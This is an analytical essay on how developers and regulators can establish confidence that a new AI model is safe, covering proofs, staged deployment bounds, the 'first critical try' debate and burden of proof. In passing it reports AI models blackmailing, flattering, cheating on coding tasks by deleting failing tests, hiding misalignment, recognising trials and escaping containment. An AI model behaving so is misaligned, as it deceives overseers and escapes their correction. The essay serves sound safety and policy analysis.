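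This problem arises even in software. In 2009, a team in Sydney completed a proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof assumed that the hardware behaved correctly. In 2018, researchers published Spectre, an attack that steals secrets by measuring tiny differences in how long a processor takes to perform operations. Proofs that ignore timing cannot rule out such an attack. Even though chips work with discrete ones and zeros, designers can still formally verify only small parts of them.

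Defenders of the approach reply that the world model need not be exact if it errs on the side of caution. The developer could allow for up to 2 litres of rain a minute. The original proof then fails, because rain can fill the tank even when the tap is shut, so the developer learns that the tank needs a drain. If the drain can remove 2 litres a minute and the device shuts the tap and opens the drain above 993 litres, the proof works again. The developer can also compare the water level with the model's predictions and switch N off if they differ.

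They add that a proof covers every input in the model, including the unusual ones attackers look for, and that this coverage matters more now that AI is making attacks much easier. They also expect AI to do much of the work of writing programs and proofs, which could make the method far cheaper.

This reply is convincing for systems that people design to be easy to verify, such as the tank. It does not help much with an agent that reads the internet and talks to people. N could persuade an employee to fill the tank with a hose, and nobody is close to modelling everything N might say to an employee. The specification is also harder to write for such an agent, because nobody has a definition of "does not mislead people" that is as precise as "no more than 1,000 litres". Proofs can therefore support parts of a safety case, such as the claim that N cannot read a certain file, but other parts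 depend on weaker evidence.

### How limited use can support wider use

A developer that can neither test nor prove the link can start with limited use of N. This worked for OpenAI's long-running model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI stopped using the model internally and later restored some access.

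To decide how fast to expand use, the developer needs to know how much confidence a clean period of limited use provides. In the earlier calculation with a uniform prior, the probability of continued clean use fell towards zero as the number of future uses grew. With conservative Bayesian inference, the developer states only the beliefs it can defend and assumes the worst case for everything else, so it doesn't have to commit to that prior or any other complete one.

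Suppose the developer can defend just one belief, that there is a probability θ that N's failure rate is zero. This might come from a proof or from the way N was built. If the rate is not zero, the developer has no idea what it is. The worst case then turns out to be a single failure rate, p. After n clean uses, the probability that the next m uses are also clean is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

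The developer looks for the value of p that makes this as small as possible. A high p is not the worst, because N would probably have failed already, and neither is a very low p, because N would probably not fail in the next m uses. If θ is 0.9 and both n and m are 3,000, the worst value is about one failure in 4,200 uses. The probability of 3,000 more clean uses is still at least 97.4 per cent. With other values of m, the guarantee is:

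| Number of future uses, compared with the clean record | Lowest probability that all are clean |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 99.6% |
| Equally many | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 92.7% |
| Any number | 90% |

These figures depend only on how far ahead the developer looks relative to the length of the record. This supports expanding use in proportion to experience, for example by doubling the total at each stage. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini have proved results of this kind for self-driving cars. They call this "bootstrapping" confidence and conclude that it is substantially sound in the right circumstances.

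Those circumstances are demanding, because N and the way people use it must stay the same, as with the rule of three, and somebody must notice every failure. The first stage has no record, so its guarantee is only the 90 per cent that the developer started with. If the developer was wrong to give a failure rate of zero a 90 per cent probability, all the figures in the table are wrong too.

Kizito Salako, Strigini and Xingyu Zhao have extended this approach to claims about a new system, N, that rest partly on the record of an old one, M. Suppose the table describes M, and the developer is 80 per cent sure, even after seeing M's record, that N is at least as reliable. The probability that N completes as many clean uses as M has is then at least 97.4 − 20 = 77.4 per cent. More experience with M could raise this figure only to 80 per cent. Once M has a good record, the developer should therefore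 focus on examining how N differs from M.

### When there is no second attempt

Staged use helps because a frequent fault will probably show up while few people depend on N, and the developer can then repair it. This is a great advantage if the first failure is as minor as a wrong invoice, but it doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe. Staged use also does not make N safer if it has a fault that the developer never finds. In the example, there is up to a 10 per cent chance that N will eventually fail, whether the developer expands its use slowly or all at once.

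Carlsmith describes this difficulty, and Yudkowsky states it more strongly in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He accepts that researchers could solve the problem if they had unlimited attempts, as in ordinary science. But he argues that they have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people will probably survive if they can build a system, see what goes wrong and fix it, so researchers should concentrate on cases where this process breaks down. It can break down because a system's abilities jump suddenly, or because nobody sees the problem. In his example, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and its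 owner shares the plans online without asking whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. Every trial was a success by the owner's standards, so a longer clean record would not have helped. The example violates the condition in Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's approach that somebody notices every failure.

According to a 2026 reply to Wentworth, he treats the possibility of learning from mistakes as a fixed fact about the world, although developers can partly control it. On this view, every plan for aligning superhuman AI includes a step whose outcome is uncertain, even plans based on theory, because theorists also learned what they know from a world without such systems. Developers should therefore try to make that step smaller, and to test even superhuman systems in ways that people would survive if the test went badly.

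For N, this could mean changing one thing at a time. The developer could first let N work for an hour, as M did, and then double the time at each stage. After seven doublings, N would be working for 128 hours, or just over five days. The developer would compare each stage with the last before continuing, and would not give N new tools or wider access along the way. If each stage took a month, N would take seven months to reach the 128-hour stage, and companies often replace their best model sooner than that. The 2026 reply concedes that such caution would probably require much less competition between companies and countries, and that some uncertainty would remain because N would still have a first opportunity to do irreversible harm.

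## Who has to prove what

Nobody can test in advance the claim that N will misuse its first opportunity for irreversible harm. Like the claim that N will be safe, it goes beyond the tests of M and needs a linking premise. A developer applies a double standard if it demands evidence about N from its critics but supports its own claim with results from M. A critic does the same by dismissing those results as speculation and then predicting N's behaviour from a theory with no better support.

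A lack of good reasons to think N is safe is not itself a reason to think it is dangerous, so a regulator can accept neither claim. But the regulator still has to decide whether the developer may train N, and that decision depends on how bad each outcome would be as well as how probable it is.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse the best-known pessimists of holding a theory that no evidence could count against. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they are replying to people who say their work will destroy the world. Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that training gives AI systems motives that developers do not choose and cannot predict. They say a system much more powerful than humans would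 kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its motives.

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that has evidence behind it and makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and they think the book offers parables instead. They do not ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. A regulator could make the same demand of N's developer, that a linking premise should have empirical support of its own.

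Barnett and colleagues draw their own evidence from current models. Millions of people use these models every day, often in situations that did not occur in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. OpenAI's models also became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail, flattery and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and resemble human failings.

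They compare the suspicion that models hide their motives to suspicion of a colleague who brings cookies to the office. The colleague could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They are right that a hypothesis does not become probable just by fitting what we see. But our trust in the colleague, like Carlsmith's trust in his friend, rests on long experience of people, and nobody has a comparable record for AI models that could misbehave undetected.

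Their two complaints also conflict. If the good behaviour of current models is evidence against the theory, then the theory does make predictions about current models. Yudkowsky and Soares have the opposite problem, because they count misbehaviour as support but say that friendly behaviour shows very little, since developers train models to be friendly. Let D be the claim that later models will be dangerous and E the observation that current ones misbehave. By the rules of probability,

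P(D) = P(D | E) P(E) + P(D | not-E) P(not-E)

P(D) is a weighted average of P(D | E) and P(D | not E), so if E raises the probability of D, the absence of E must lower it. The two changes can differ in size. Suppose that D has a probability of 30 per cent, and that current models would misbehave with probability 0.9 if D is true and 0.6 if it is false. Misbehaviour then raises the probability of D to 39 per cent, while its absence lowers it to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore argue that friendliness is weak evidence against D, but not that it is no evidence.

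### The published replies

In a reply to the essay, the LessWrong writer S.K. argues that some misbehaviour does look alien, such as the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models developed. S.K. also argues that human drives would not be reassuring, because humans have committed genocide. So even if Barnett and colleagues are right that the misbehaviour looks human, a much more powerful model would not necessarily be safe.

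The two sides also disagree about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which gave humans tastes nobody could have predicted, such as one for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can change only genes, whereas developers adjust every parameter of a neural network. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since people raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest usually condemn it too. S.K. replies that upbringing has been much less reliable at preventing sex outside marriage. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay adds that developers adjust the parameters through a fairly simple scoring rule, so they can change every parameter without being able to choose the resulting motives. Both comparisons need a linking premise, and neither side has tested its own on models more capable than humans.

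The book's claim that people will get only one attempt is more important for N. In reply, Barnett and colleagues say that there are many stages between a powerless system and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not conquer anyone. They argue that AI systems will pass through similar stages and that people can correct problems as they appear. S.K. responds with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an intermediate model becomes misaligned and nobody notices, because researchers cannot read its reasoning. The story shows that Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on people noticing the problem at one of the intermediate stages, though it is not evidence that they will fail to notice.

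Another commenter on the Forum rejects the demand for empirical evidence altogether. If an argument shows that a future system would have a certain flaw, the commenter thinks it is silly to reply that nobody has observed the flaw yet. The commenter also complains that when researchers produce such a flaw in the laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. That complaint is fair if the critics asked for the experiment. But a valid argument about N still has premises about the world, and those need evidence just as the developer's premises do.

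### Where the predictions differ

Much of this dispute could be settled now if the two sides made different predictions about current models, but they mostly make the same prediction about takeover attempts. As S.K. points out, no current model could survive without people or seize power, so it would gain nothing by trying. An optimist and a pessimist can both expect no attempts, so the absence of attempts favours neither side.

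They also both expect models to cheat, and a theory gains little support from a correct prediction that its rivals would also have made. Some people credit Yudkowsky's circle with predicting the cheating, but a third commenter on the Forum traces it back to at least 1998, when researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

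The expectations differ more on whether developers' control improves from one model to the next. Barnett and colleagues expect the improvement to continue. GPT-6.1 Astra was a setback for that view, although they would also have expected OpenAI to find the problem before release, as it did. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one reader argues that confidence in the alignment of Anthropic's models is falling, because the company's checks rely on the models being unable to hide misalignment. Another notes progress, since current models are less likely than earlier ones to "fix" a program by deleting the tests it failed.

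The clearest difference concerns the speed of progress. One commenter recalls that in about 2018 they found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself to superintelligence within months before anyone had built something remotely comparable. The commenter would have made worse predictions if they had trusted Yudkowsky's writings. Defenders now say those writings only treated such a jump as possible. If so, Yudkowsky predicted less than many readers thought, and the charge of vagueness has some force. But Yudkowsky's record is not all bad. Another commenter thinks the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual change, has been somewhat more accurate, but recalls that Christiano lost a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

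So the predictions for current systems differ mainly about how AI develops. They hardly differ on what a model would do if it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Present evidence barely changes either side's probabilities on that question, and calling one side's view unfalsifiable does not make the other's more probable.

### Hume and the limits of argument

Some defenders of empiricism appeal to Hume to argue that nobody should start with an extreme probability of catastrophe. "A sufficiently intelligent AI would cause a catastrophe" is a claim about cause and effect, and Hume held that we learn about causes only from experience. Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so we cannot work out by reasoning alone what it would do. They also cite Hume's *History of England*, where events depend on so many circumstances that no one at the time could have foreseen them. They conclude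 that everyone should be less certain about the risk, not that people should ignore it.

This counts just as much against confident claims that superintelligence would be safe, and against very low estimates of the risk. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that future evidence will justify a risk estimate of at least 5 per cent, their estimate today must be at least 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million is therefore claiming that such evidence will almost certainly never appear.

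A related charge is that people build arguments about superintelligence so that no evidence can count against them. If a critic cites the history of other technologies, they reply that superintelligence is unlike any of those, and if the critic mentions an obstacle, they reply that enough intelligence would overcome it. Since nobody has specified the system in detail, they can always claim that it differs from known cases in whatever way they need.

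Someone who uses all of these replies has made their view immune to evidence, but any one of them may be correct. Electricity's failure to automate all intellectual work tells us very little about whether AI will, because AI, unlike electricity, performs such work directly. A theory can also still have content if it leaves something open, such as when the investment scheme in Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue will collapse. A fairer test is to ask people in advance which differences matter and what they would expect to see if they were wrong. N's developer should have to answer these questions too, since "this model has better training" can explain away any bad result from an earlier model.

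### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions while this argument continues. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people who expect human-level AI soon rely on narratives and improvised models. It uses "evidence" as in evidence-based policy, where governments choose measures because research supports them, but research on AI may arrive too late to inform those choices.

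The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Its February 2026 edition explains that AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may introduce ineffective rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

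In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should base AI policy on credible evidence and adopt rules that produce more of it. For example, governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. This approach is attractive because a government with no standard of evidence could spend its effort on an imaginary danger and miss a real one.

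In the same year Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned against setting the standard too high. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also think a high standard leads governments to neglect harms that are unprecedented or difficult to measure. Applied to disclosure, it can create a circle:

1. The government will require companies to disclose safety information only after it has strong evidence of a serious risk.
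2. Much of that evidence is inside the companies.
3. The companies will not disclose it unless the government requires them to.

Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to help people find and study risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several similar measures. The two groups disagree more about how dangerous it is to make "evidence-based" a condition for acting than about what governments should do first. The demand for evidence is not wrong just because tobacco companies misused it.

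Governments can break the circle by requiring less evidence for cheaper rules. A rule that costs C a year and has a probability q of preventing a loss L in that year is worth having, on average, if qL is greater than C. If a duty to report incidents costs companies $10 million a year, it needs only a slightly better than 1 per cent chance of preventing a $1 billion accident. A ban that costs $10 billion a year would not be worth it even if it were certain to prevent that accident. Reporting duties would also make the public less dependent on companies' goodwill. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators could study the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI gave them access.

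### One level of confidence and two decisions

A claim can be probable and still not be a good enough reason to act. S.K. imagines a superintelligence with a 20 per cent chance of committing genocide and an 80 per cent chance of creating a utopia. Someone who predicts the utopia will probably be right, but S.K. thinks nobody should build the system until the chance of genocide is negligible.

The earlier threshold for relying on a safety claim, L / (B + L), makes this precise. B is the benefit if N is safe, and L is the loss if it is not. Suppose N's developer is 90 per cent confident that N is safe. It can try N for a month inside the company, where it can stop N and repair any damage, or it can publish N's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone could then copy and nobody could recall.

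| | Internal trial | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if N is safe | $2 million | $500 million |
| Loss if N is unsafe | $10 million | $20 billion |
| Confidence needed | 83.3% | 97.6% |
| Average result at 90% confidence | Gain of $0.8 million | Loss of $1.55 billion |

The same 90 per cent justifies the trial but not the release, because the release requires stronger evidence. The developer can therefore consistently go ahead with the trial and hold back the release.

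The trial can also change the second decision. If an unsafe N would reveal itself during the trial with probability 0.8, a clean trial raises the developer's confidence to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 97.8%

This is just enough to justify publishing the weights. If N is good at recognising trials, a trial might have only a 0.4 probability of exposing an unsafe N. A clean trial then raises confidence that N is safe to 93.8 per cent, and the developer should keep the weights private.

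In the first case, the chance to publish later raises the trial's average value by $50 million. But the $10 million figure for the loss holds only if the trial is reversible. If an unsafe N had one chance in 20 of escaping and doing $20 billion of damage, escapes would cost $100 million on average, which is more than the trial is worth. The developer therefore needs strong evidence that its containment works before it can treat a trial as the cautious option.

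The calculation also depends on whose losses count. If the developer expected to pay only $1 billion of the $20 billion, with other people bearing the rest, it would need only 67 per cent confidence to profit from publishing. It could be honest about the evidence and calculate correctly, yet still impose a large risk on everyone else.

### Placing the burden on developers

In aviation and medicine, governments deal with this problem by making the company show that its product is safe. An American aircraft maker must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. A drug maker must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and, since 1962, that it works. Congress added the second requirement after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly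 outside the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the company for more evidence, without having to prove that the drug was harmful.

There are good reasons to treat AI developers similarly. They choose to create the risk, they receive much of the profit, and they have the models, transcripts and money to run tests. If critics had to prove that N was dangerous, the developer could win by keeping its evidence secret. And if N were dangerous only when it had a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, critics might not have proof until the catastrophe happened.

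But neither regulator requires certainty. Drug makers usually begin with a few dozen volunteers and expand to thousands, much like the staged use of N. Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to approve drugs for serious illnesses because they improve a stand-in measurement that probably predicts a benefit to patients, on condition that the company carries out further trials. This got HIV drugs to patients sooner, but the linking premise can be false. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to save lives. A trial then found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

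Making the company responsible for the evidence also fails if no independent party checks it. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

The main argument against this burden is that delay does harm. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching the American market by more than half, though other economists attributed part of the fall to other causes. Regulators may also be too cautious because the public blames them for approving harmful drugs but rarely notices the patients who die waiting for a good one. If N could speed up medical research, delaying it could also lead to deaths.

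The decision rule can include this cost. If postponing the release of a safe N would cost the public another $1 billion, the benefit of publishing rises to $1.5 billion and the confidence needed falls from 97.6 to 93 per cent. That is still above 90 per cent, but a large enough cost of delay would reverse the decision. And if another year of work would not make N safer or reveal more about it, waiting would postpone the benefits without reducing the risk.

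Critics of the burden also fear a standard that no new technology could meet. Aviation regulators can be demanding partly because they have a century of accidents to learn from, and nobody has a comparable record for models that work alone for days. N's developer could not prove that N would never cause a catastrophe, however safe N was. The regulator therefore has to specify how much confidence is required at each stage of use and what evidence could justify it. The developer can present that evidence in a safety case. OpenAI's proposal that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems places the burden on them but does not specify how much is sufficient. A developer should not set the required level for itself if other people would bear most of the loss.
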